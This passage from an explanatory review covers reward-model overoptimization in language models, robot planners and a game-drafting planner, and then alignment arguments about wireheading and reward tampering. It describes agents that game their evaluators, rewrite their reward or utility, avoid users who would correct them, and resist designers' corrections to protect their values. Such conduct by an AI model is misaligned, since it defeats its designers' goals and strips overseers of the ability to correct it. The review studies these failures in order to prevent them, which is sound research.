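Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to the two causes. The optimizer's curse makes true quality rise more slowly than the score, which lowers $\alpha$. They expect that most of $\beta$, and therefore most of the decline, comes from leaving the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and optimization will then produce answers far longer than any in the data. The experiment did not separate the causes, so this is an interpretation of the fitted curves. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. The size of the language model had little effect on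 the amount of over-optimization, though the experiment included only two sizes.

Later work found the same curve with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proved that, for several ways of choosing among sampled answers, true quality has at most one peak as selection gets stronger. An engineer with true scores for one set of answers can therefore find the peak once and keep selection at that strength.

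How far away the peak lies depends on how much the evaluator has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain from $M$ pairwise comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \tau\sqrt{2\min\{d^2,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ answers, so the data can identify at most the best of about $2pM$ suitable ones. The best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws, as in the optimizer's curse. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by just 37%.

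Once $d^2$ reaches about $\log(pM)$, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting errors. For best-of-N, the useful number of candidates therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and the highest true quality they reached closely followed the predicted growth. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, but the predicted form fitted better for the two larger ones.

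### Robots that plan against human preferences

In November 2026, Bakshi and Bose measured how errors in the value estimate affect a planner that acts, observes and replans. Their planner starts with a cloned policy, which is trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step it makes 256 noisy copies of the next 20 actions this policy would take. An evaluator scores each copy, and model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the copies, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Lowering MPPI's temperature intensifies the search by shifting more weight to the highest-scoring copies. In the main tests the planner used the true simulator as its world model, so it made no prediction errors.

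The evaluators were small neural networks that learned from choices between two recorded clips, made by people or by a program. Crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for two simulated walking robots, a "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. For a simulated arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate, a program supplied noisy labels, and the two researchers also compared clips without knowing the true returns. The table gives the average true return.

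| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With human labels, hard search lowered the return on the drawer task from 898 to 216. The arm opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs with hard search, compared with 10 of 10 with the cloned policy. When hard search used the true reward, it did better than the cloned policy on every task except the hopper, where 20 steps of planning are too few to predict a fall. So on most tasks the search worked well, and the evaluator caused the poor results.

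Engineers normally check a trained evaluator by setting aside some labelled pairs and counting how many it orders correctly. This check didn't reveal the problem. The evaluator that learned from human labels got 97% right, the best result in the study, but was the worst one to plan against. The problem came from the 55 pairs out of 300 that the labeller had marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in the true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when they used only the pairs the labeller could decide, also in the true order. People can easily prefer an open drawer to a closed one, but a planner has to choose among 256 similar movements, which depends on the close comparisons that people can't make.

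Correlations on the planner's own proposals were more informative than results on held-out or recorded data. The drawer evaluator trained on 500 synthetic labels ordered 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the plans it had to compare. The hopper evaluator's correlation was only 0.08 at single steps on recorded data, but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

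Bakshi and Bose also compared the evaluator's scores for the robot's executed behaviour under gentle and hard search. With synthetic drawer labels, harder search raised the score while the true return fell. The arm parked in a corner that was absent from the recordings but received a high score, which fits the explanation that search went beyond the recorded data. With human labels, both the score and the true return fell. The arm kept choosing plans that looked good and then abandoning them, pulling about 10 cm short of the handle, which looks more like the optimizer's curse repeated at every step. Both explanations are the researchers' interpretations, and no experiment tested them directly.

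Hard search also lowered the return on the cheetah and drawer tasks when the planner used a learned world model instead of the perfect simulator. An evaluator that saw camera images ordered 87% of held-out pairs correctly, but hard search against it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs. The evidence is limited to small networks in simulation, human labels from two people on two tasks, and usually 10 runs per result.

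### How hard a planner can safely search

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how much a planner can rely on such scores. Suppose it has $N$ plans, and plan $i$ has a weight $w_i$ in the final average. The weights average 1, so equal weights of 1 mean no search. The distance the planner has moved away from equal weights is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (w_i - 1)^2}$$

Putting all the weight on one plan out of 256 gives a distance of about 16. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain the evaluator predicts from the new weights, $\Delta$ the true gain, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the evaluator's error across the plans. The prediction can then be wrong by at most $\sigma s$, and the planner can guarantee a gain of

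$$\Delta \ge \hat\Delta - \sigma s$$

No better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the errors, because they might be largest on precisely the plans the planner favours. The theorem gives the weights that make this guarantee as large as possible. If $\sigma$ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores themselves, no weights can guarantee a gain, and the safest choice is not to search. If it is smaller, the best weights are

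$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat J_i - c}{\lambda}\right), \qquad \text{with } \lambda s = \sigma$$

where $\hat J_i$ is the score of plan $i$, $c$ makes the weights average 1, and $\lambda$ is the temperature. Plans that score below $c$ get no weight. The condition $\lambda s = \sigma$ sets the strength of the search, since a larger error spread requires a higher temperature and more even weights.

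For example, suppose four plans score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The standard deviation of the scores is 1.12.

| Error spread $\sigma$ | Best shares of the weight, lowest score to highest | Guaranteed gain | Guarantee if all the weight goes to the top plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0%, 0%, 15%, 85% | +0.65 | +0.63 |
| 1.0 | 0%, 13%, 33%, 54% | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| 1.2 | 25% each | 0 | −0.58 |

When the evaluator is fairly accurate, picking the top plan is nearly as safe as using the best weights. With an error spread of 1.0, picking the top plan could leave the agent worse off than not searching. This risk grows with the number of plans. If the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top score is about 2.8 above the average. With an error spread of 0.5, that gap could be overestimated by up to 8 points, so the top plan's true value could be 5.2 below the average.

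Real errors rarely combine in the worst possible way, so a planner that follows the theorem gives up some gain for safety. Bakshi and Bose compared the theorem's weights with hard MPPI search at 2,042 states, using the true error spread. The theorem's weights never lost true return. Hard MPPI search had a higher average gain in 10 of 13 settings, but at its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations of true return. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

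On a working robot $\sigma$ is unknown, so Bakshi and Bose estimate it from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks each pair, and $a$ is the share of pairs on which the evaluator agrees with that ranking. Assuming normal distributions, the correlation between the scores and the true returns is $\rho = \sin(\pi(a - \tfrac12))$, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the scores times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Agreement on 75 pairs gives a correlation of 0.71 and an error spread 71% as large as the spread of the scores. If the evaluator agrees on 50 pairs or fewer, the planner doesn't search.

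Even with the right $\sigma$, the theorem covers only the choice among plans in one state. It doesn't cover consequences beyond the 20-step horizon, which caused most of the loss on the plate task.

### Leaving the data without much harm

*Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reached a different conclusion. The study covers drafting in the video game *Heroes of the Storm*, in which two teams take turns banning and picking characters from a pool of 90 until each team has five. A network trained on about 1.9 million recorded drafts predicts the winner from the draft alone with 57.5% accuracy. The planner uses AlphaZero's selection rule, completes each draft with moves that imitate human drafting, and scores the finished teams with this network.

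Segan and colleagues called a team rare if it contained three heroes that people had fielded together fewer than 25 times in the training data. Only 5% of human teams met this definition, but 63% of the planner's did. To check whether the evaluator was less accurate on rare teams, they tested it on 260,539 later games. They examined the part of its predictions based on how well heroes combine, beyond their individual strengths. About 92% of this predicted effect appeared in the results of rare teams and 87% in those of common ones, so the evaluator was no less accurate on rare teams.

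The optimizer's curse appeared in the 10% of teams whose combinations the evaluator rated most highly. These teams won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted. The shortfall was the same for rare and common teams, so avoiding rare teams would not have removed it.

Nobody can replay a real match with a different draft, so Segan and colleagues used the same data to build simulated worlds in which every possible team had a known true strength. Giving the planner the true values raised its chance of winning by an average of 1.6 points, which is the loss the evaluator's errors had caused. Forbidding picks that created a rare trio lowered the chance of winning by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most of the worlds, even after counting any benefit from avoiding errors. The ban lowered it by 3.0 points for a planner that knew the true values, because many rare teams were good.

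The ban would have offset the loss it caused only if every rare team were about 4.5 points worse than the evaluator predicted. In the real games, the difference appears to be at most about 2 points. However, people chose all the teams in those games, and a planner may choose rare teams for which the evaluator's errors are larger. The simulated worlds provide weak evidence of this. When Segan and colleagues refitted their model to data from such a world, its 90% intervals contained the true value for 89% to 90% of human teams but only 63% to 89% of the planner's teams.

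### Why the results differ

The drafting evaluator learned from nearly two million game results, while the robots' evaluators learned from 300 to 2,000 comparisons. The amount of data matters: on the drawer task, hard search was harmful with 500 synthetic labels but helpful with 2,000, when it reached a return of 948. On the plate task, however, hard search still cut the return from 977 to 319 with 2,000 labels.

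The planner in the game also stayed closer to the training data than the robot arm did. In most of its rare teams, people had fielded the least common trio of heroes 10 to 24 times, and only one team in 17,200 contained a trio that never appeared in training. The evaluator could also estimate an unusual team's strength from statistics on single heroes and pairs. The robot arm went to places for which the evaluator had no comparable data.

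A draft also takes only eight decisions, after which the evaluator scores a finished team. The arm replans 150 times, and each bad action can take it to a state where the evaluator is less reliable. In every task where hard search made results worse, except the cheetah, the evaluator ranked plans less accurately in the states that search reached than in those the cloned policy visited. Neither of these studies included opponents like KataGo's, which deliberately steered it into positions it misjudged.

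Distance from the data alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. On another arm task, opening a window, most states lay outside the recordings even without search, yet hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. Search can also fail close to the data if the evaluator can't rank the options there. Bakshi and Bose's correlation on the planner's proposals measures that ability directly, and an engineer can estimate it from a hundred comparisons before deciding how hard to search.

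### What the remedies cost

Bakshi and Bose tried several remedies on the same tasks. The cautious ensemble trains five evaluators and subtracts the standard deviation of their scores from the average score. The method in the next row applies weights of the form given in the theorem to the plain average of the five scores, with a fixed low temperature. The calibrated limit sets the temperature using 100 pairs ranked by true return.

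| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Theorem's weights, fixed temperature | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Calibrated limit | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Weaker search was the most dependable approach. The calibrated limit kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks and succeeded in every run, largely because it searched very little. With the human labels, it didn't search at all. It gained less on the window task, where searching hard would have been fine. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty for divergence to the training reward had the same effect as stopping earlier. The penalty avoided some over-optimization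 but didn't improve quality at the same divergence.

The limit also depends on who ranks the 100 pairs, because a person who shares the evaluator's mistakes can't reveal them. When the researcher who had labelled the human training data also ranked the pairs, the planner relied too much on the evaluator and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened the drawer in all 10.

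Ensembles have a similar weakness. If $J$ evaluators each have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, bound how much the best-scored of $K$ candidates is overrated. Leaving aside errors that affect all candidates equally, the average overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ is the square of the error spread. For 100 candidates and a spread of 0.1 per evaluator, the bound is 0.30 with one evaluator. Averaging five evaluators lowers it to 0.14 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.24 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, adding more evaluators cannot lower it below 0.21.

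Like the networks in Labiosa and Hanna's gate, the evaluators can agree and still share an error. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone are not enough to distinguish such an error from a real difference in quality, so some outside measure of quality is necessary. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. Their cautious ensemble worked well on the drawer task with synthetic labels, where the evaluators disagreed about the unvisited corner, but slightly worsened results on the plate task. In the drafting game, subtracting the disagreement of 20 evaluators hardly changed the planner's choices, and the estimated loss was 0.2 points.

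Another kind of penalty is based on how unusual an option is. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted its error from the reward model's score. On GSM8K, best-of-N with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates. The penalty takes about as much computation as the original scoring.

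However, much of that gain may come from the reward model being weak. Choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward model's score, scored 80.3% with 512 candidates. On a set of harder reasoning problems from other fields, typicality alone scored 22.1%, the reward model alone 1.7%, and the two combined 11.0%. This kind of penalty works when unusual answers tend to be wrong. In the drafting game, unusual teams were often good, and a rule that favoured familiar teams would have discarded them.

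Staying on support is the bluntest version of that rule, and stricter minimums lowered performance more in the game. Requiring every trio to have appeared at least 10 times lowered performance by 0.6 points, while a minimum of 200 lowered it by 6.0. Segan and colleagues made the loss much smaller by also applying the minimum during training, so that the planner's prior learned which well-covered teams were good. With a minimum of 25, the loss fell from 2.6 points to 1.1. When the restricted planner also searched before each pick, it did about as well as the ordinary unrestricted policy (+0.8 points, 95% interval −0.5 to 2.0), and only 0.3% of its teams were rare. Conservative and implicit Q-learning, two standard training methods that keep an agent close to recorded choices, did far worse, losing about 19 points.

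Labelling the planner's own proposals corrects the evaluator's errors, whereas the other remedies work around them. It gave Bakshi and Bose their best results on the drawer. They trained an evaluator on 250 pairs of recorded clips, let the planner search against it, and labelled 250 pairs of the resulting attempts. With both sets of labels, hard search scored 834, compared with 504 when all 500 pairs were recorded clips. Combining these labels with the cautious ensemble gave a score of 975, higher than the cloned policy's and about the same as with 2,000 recorded pairs.

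Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a similar benefit from collecting new labels in several rounds. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, with the same constants, true quality is higher by $\beta d\log k$ than with one round. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. In this model, the new labels reduce the damage from leaving the data but don't change the optimizer's curse.

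The robot has to carry out bad plans before anyone can label them, which is easy in a simulator but may be expensive or dangerous elsewhere. The new labels also help less when the evaluator already has plenty of data. Segan and colleagues simulated a drafting assistant that deliberately recommends uncertain teams to learn from the results. With 2,000 recommended drafts a week, a year of this exploration would raise the chance of winning by at most 0.13 to 0.22 points per draft.

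## Which part holds the agent's goals

When a planner picks a plan that its evaluator overrates, the agent fails at its designer's task, even though it may have worked exactly as built by finding a plan with a high score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, therefore ask which part of such an agent determines its goal.

Suppose the courier robot gets a reward of 1 whenever a scanner at the front desk reads a parcel's barcode. Its designers want parcels delivered, its reward depends on the scanner, and its planner chooses actions that the value function currently rates highly. In ordinary work, all three lead to the same actions, but not if the robot can earn the reward by holding a spare barcode under the scanner and leaving the parcels in the storeroom.

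Much of the debate uses a three-part model. A fixed reward function scores what happens, a value function learns to predict future reward and corrects its predictions with each new reward, and a planner uses the value function to choose actions. LeCun's intrinsic cost corresponds to the reward function, and his critic to the value function. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) compares the intrinsic cost to innate human drives such as hunger and pain. Byrnes, who works on AI designs that resemble the brain, places the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain.

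### Why an agent might leave its reward alone

Rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. Researchers call the equivalent in AI wireheading, and an agent that maximises its reward signal seems to have every reason to do it. The argument that some agents would refuse has four premises:

- The agent chooses a plan by predicting its consequences.
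- It scores those consequences by the values it has now, not by the values it would have afterwards.
- It foresees how tampering would change its later behaviour.
- By its present values, that later behaviour is worse.

If all four hold, tampering gets a low score and the agent does something else. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of this for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, dropped that condition. Their agents can replace their own utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1, at any time. Let $u_t$ be the function at time $t$ and $h_k$ the history up to step $k$. An agent can value a plan in either of these ways:

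$$\text{later values: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}(h_k) \qquad \text{present values: } \mathbb{E}\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)$$

Suppose deliveries earn the courier robot 0.6 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, so continuing to deliver is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. The robot could instead rewrite its utility function to always return 1, and then stand idle. This is worth 10 by its later values, so an agent of the first kind makes the change. Idleness is worth 0 by its present values, so an agent of the second kind keeps working. The second agent also has to predict that it would stand idle. If it assumes that it would go on delivering parcels after the change, both options look worth 6, and it may rewrite itself by accident.

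The theorem assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do. An agent that protects its values also protects mistaken ones, so it would resist designers who tried to correct them and might disable its own learning.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the trade-off with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area in a small grid world. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent visits the user's square, but the agent can also change the reward settings itself by standing on the squares that hold them.

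| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Makes both objects pay, then collects both |
| By its present reward function, foreseeing that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, ignoring that effect | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and ends up collecting diamonds |
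| By what the user wants, treating corrections as evidence | Visits the user early, then collects diamonds |

The agent in the third row can be corrected because it is indifferent to changes in its reward function, but the same indifference could let the courier robot rewrite itself by accident. All four results follow from the definitions, and the paper leaves experimental checks to future work.

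Whether an agent evaluates plans by its current values depends on its design. LeCun's planner applies the intrinsic cost module to predicted states, so it would use its current module to evaluate a plan to replace that module. TD-MPC2 and MuZero learn to predict the reward signal. If their training data included successful tampering with that signal, they would predict a high reward for more tampering.

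The 2016 theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, so it doesn't rule out an agent changing the function's input, as the robot does with its spare barcode. Hibbard's remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that has put a fake barcode under the scanner still believes that no parcel has arrived, so a score based on that belief stays low. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly, which is difficult when they are a list of numbers inside a neural network.

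### When the values keep updating

In the three-part model, present values offer only temporary protection because each reward changes them. Suppose the robot's value function assigns a value of 0.1 to the barcode trick and 0.6 to an honest delivery. While exploring at random, the robot tries the trick and gets a reward of 1. If each trial moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1, the trick's value reaches 0.61 after eight trials. The robot's present values then favour the trick, and by the same argument it has a reason to resist any attempt to change them back.

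A robot that foresaw this could avoid the first trial. Similarly, Byrnes points out that people can know heroin would be intensely rewarding and still not seek it out. Byrnes takes this as a reason to think tampering isn't inevitable, but still considers it a serious possibility, especially since nobody has shown how to rule it out.

Another response is to build an agent that expects its values to change. Daniel Dewey proposed *value learning*, in which the agent is uncertain about the right utility function and learns about it from experience. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such an agent shouldn't judge plans only by its current beliefs. An agent that did so would have a reason to stop learning, because its later self would pursue something slightly different. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a sandwich-delivery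 drone that has to judge each action by the utility function it will have afterwards.

An agent that evaluates plans using its future beliefs may try to control what it learns. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a chess program assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to it being worth +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the program loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at +1, it will later conclude from the sensor that losing is worth +1. It therefore gives this plan a value of 1 and ranks it above the neutral position.

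Their solution allows an action only if, in every state $s$ it might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

for every reward $r$. $B$ is the probability that the agent will receive $r$, and $C$ is the probability, given its beliefs about the utility function, that the state is really worth $r$. With the sensor fixed, $B$ gives a reward of +1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives it only 1/3, so the plan is forbidden. Losing with a working sensor is allowed but has an expected value of $-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$, so the program chooses the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it gets, but it can't gain by planning to be misled.

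Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy model with 20 states, some of which had a faulty reward sensor. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the new rule left the agent only states with a working sensor to choose from. The test involved a single decision and ten candidate utility functions, and the agent was given two states known to be free of tampering, so it provides little evidence about agents that act over many steps.

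### Is reward a target or a piece of evidence?

Everitt and Hutter's agent interprets reward differently from the three-part model. It has a model of the reward, $B$, and separate beliefs about what is valuable, $C$. Some alignment researchers think people work this way. A person can predict that heroin would strongly activate the brain's reward system without concluding that it is worth having, because the prediction and the judgement are stored separately.

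The difference matters most after tampering has succeeded once. If learning moves the value function towards whatever reward the robot receives, eight rewards from the barcode trick will raise the trick's estimated value, even if the robot knows exactly how it got them. If the robot instead treats reward as evidence about what matters, it can attribute all eight rewards to the fake barcode and learn nothing from them about the trick's value.

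Byrnes favours the first account, in which the value function is separate from the world model and is trained directly on reward. The world model may include a description of the value function, but that description isn't the value function itself, just as a mental image of an arm isn't an arm. Byrnes also asks how a particular quantity in a world model would come to control decisions. A defender of the other account replied that some of the structure is probably built in, but didn't know the details. The defender also conceded that people sometimes knowingly act against their values, so estimated values can't directly drive each decision.

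*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that an agent that treats reward as evidence can never settle by observation what the reward is evidence of. If every reward so far came from a scanned parcel, the data fit "deliver parcels" and "make the scanner register" equally well. Successful tampering wouldn't refute the second reading either. The designer therefore has to build in an assumption about how reward relates to the intended goal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that if this assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

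### Why an agent might fool its own evaluator

An agent can leave its reward and its evaluator untouched and still defeat their purpose. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argue that this is what to expect from a planner whose only aim is a high score. Their argument can also be set out in four premises:

- The planner is built to find the plan that the evaluator rates highest.
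- It searches a very large space of possible plans.
- Any evaluator that people can build will badly overrate some plans in that space.
- Some of those plans score higher than any plan that is really good.

The planner will then choose a plan that the evaluator mistakenly rates highly. Turner and Baker distinguish this from tampering, because the evaluator can be a formula that the agent applies to imagined futures rather than a physical device. Judging plans by the agent's present values doesn't help, because the present evaluator is what overrates the plan.

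They illustrate the argument with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard. The other cares only about plans that his mother would rate as hard-working, and he uses a mental model of her to predict her ratings. If she is attracted to the gym teacher and unconsciously rates time near him too highly, the second child starts spending time near the teacher. As this child gets cleverer, he finds stranger flaws in her judgement, while the first child has no reason to look for them.

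According to Byrnes, the planner in LeCun's architecture could exploit errors in two modules, the intrinsic cost and the critic. If the designers trained a network on video that people had labelled for signs of human happiness, and put it in the intrinsic cost module, the machine might discover that films with certain odd textures score better than happy people do. The critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike anything the machine has experienced, such as using a new technology, and the planner will favour any plan that the critic mistakenly rates as low in cost. The machine can correct the critic after carrying out the plan and incurring the cost, but it can't correct the intrinsic cost module in this way because LeCun's design makes that module immutable.

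*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture that might address these problems. Byrnes also outlines a proposal in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI*, but doesn't claim to have a strong reason to believe it would or wouldn't work.

Experiments support part of Turner and Baker's argument. When Bakshi and Bose's robot arm searched harder, it found plans that its evaluator overrated, but the evaluator's errors did little harm in Segan and colleagues' drafting game. Neither planner understood how its evaluator worked. The claim that a much more capable planner would defeat any evaluator people could build is an extrapolation from results like these.

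### Narrower searches and better evaluators

Turner and Baker accept that the problem varies in severity. Someone choosing among three research projects may slightly overrate the one they pick, but is unlikely to have picked it because of a disastrous flaw in their own judgement. Many working planners also limit their search, as MuZero does with its prior, and so risk missing the unusual solutions that make planning worthwhile. A commenter on the essay argued that developers will probably need planning anyway and must find a way to make it safe. Turner replied that planning itself isn't the problem, but had no proposal for getting the benefits of search without its risks.

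An evaluator that improves along with the planner might recognise attempts to deceive it, because checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker answer that this advantage disappears when the planner knows how its plans are evaluated and designs them to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses. Turner's personal estimate is that developers have about a 95% chance of failing to train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent planner. The closest experimental evidence comes from Go, where new adversaries beat even the retrained versions of KataGo, although those adversaries were separate programs trained to win rather than KataGo's own planner.

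An agent can't exploit an evaluator that gives 1 to a single approved plan and 0 to everything else, but the designer must already know that plan. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues make the same point about a reward function that gives reward only for following one policy. It would usually be easier to program that policy directly.

### Values that shape the search

Turner proposes building an agent like the first child instead. In Turner's account, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A person who values sweets notices them in a shop and thinks of ways to get them when hungry. These habits don't have to be perfect measures of how good a future is, because the person isn't searching for whatever would activate them most strongly. During training, reward strengthens some influences and weakens others, but the trained agent need not have reward as its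 goal.

Philosophers have also questioned whether values can be reduced to a single score. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz argues that identifying a person's values with either the expected value of actions or the reward of outcomes is incomplete.

Turner sketches how an agent that values diamonds might plan. It starts with an empty plan, thinks of five changes, and accepts the first one that it predicts will produce more diamonds. It repeats this until it can't find an improvement. Its values also affect what it thinks about next. It has a reason to avoid any line of thought that it predicts would mislead it into choosing a plan that yields few diamonds.

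This agent still compares predicted outcomes, so a long enough series of improvements could exploit errors in its predictions, as too many gradient steps did in CriticJEPA. Turner claims only that the agent isn't looking for such errors, not that it can't make them. In one example that Turner accepted, the hard-working child reads about neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain to make him less easily distracted.

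Avoiding self-deception also helps only if the agent recognizes that a plan exploits a flaw in its critic. Byrnes points out that the agent may see a clever solution in a plan that its designers regard as such an exploit. Others add that the rewards used to instil values also come from a fallible evaluator. If the courier robot is rewarded for the barcode trick during training, it may come to value the trick itself, even if it never searches for high scores. Preferences built into the way an agent forms plans can also fail in unfamiliar situations, as the Sokoban network's preference for short routes did.
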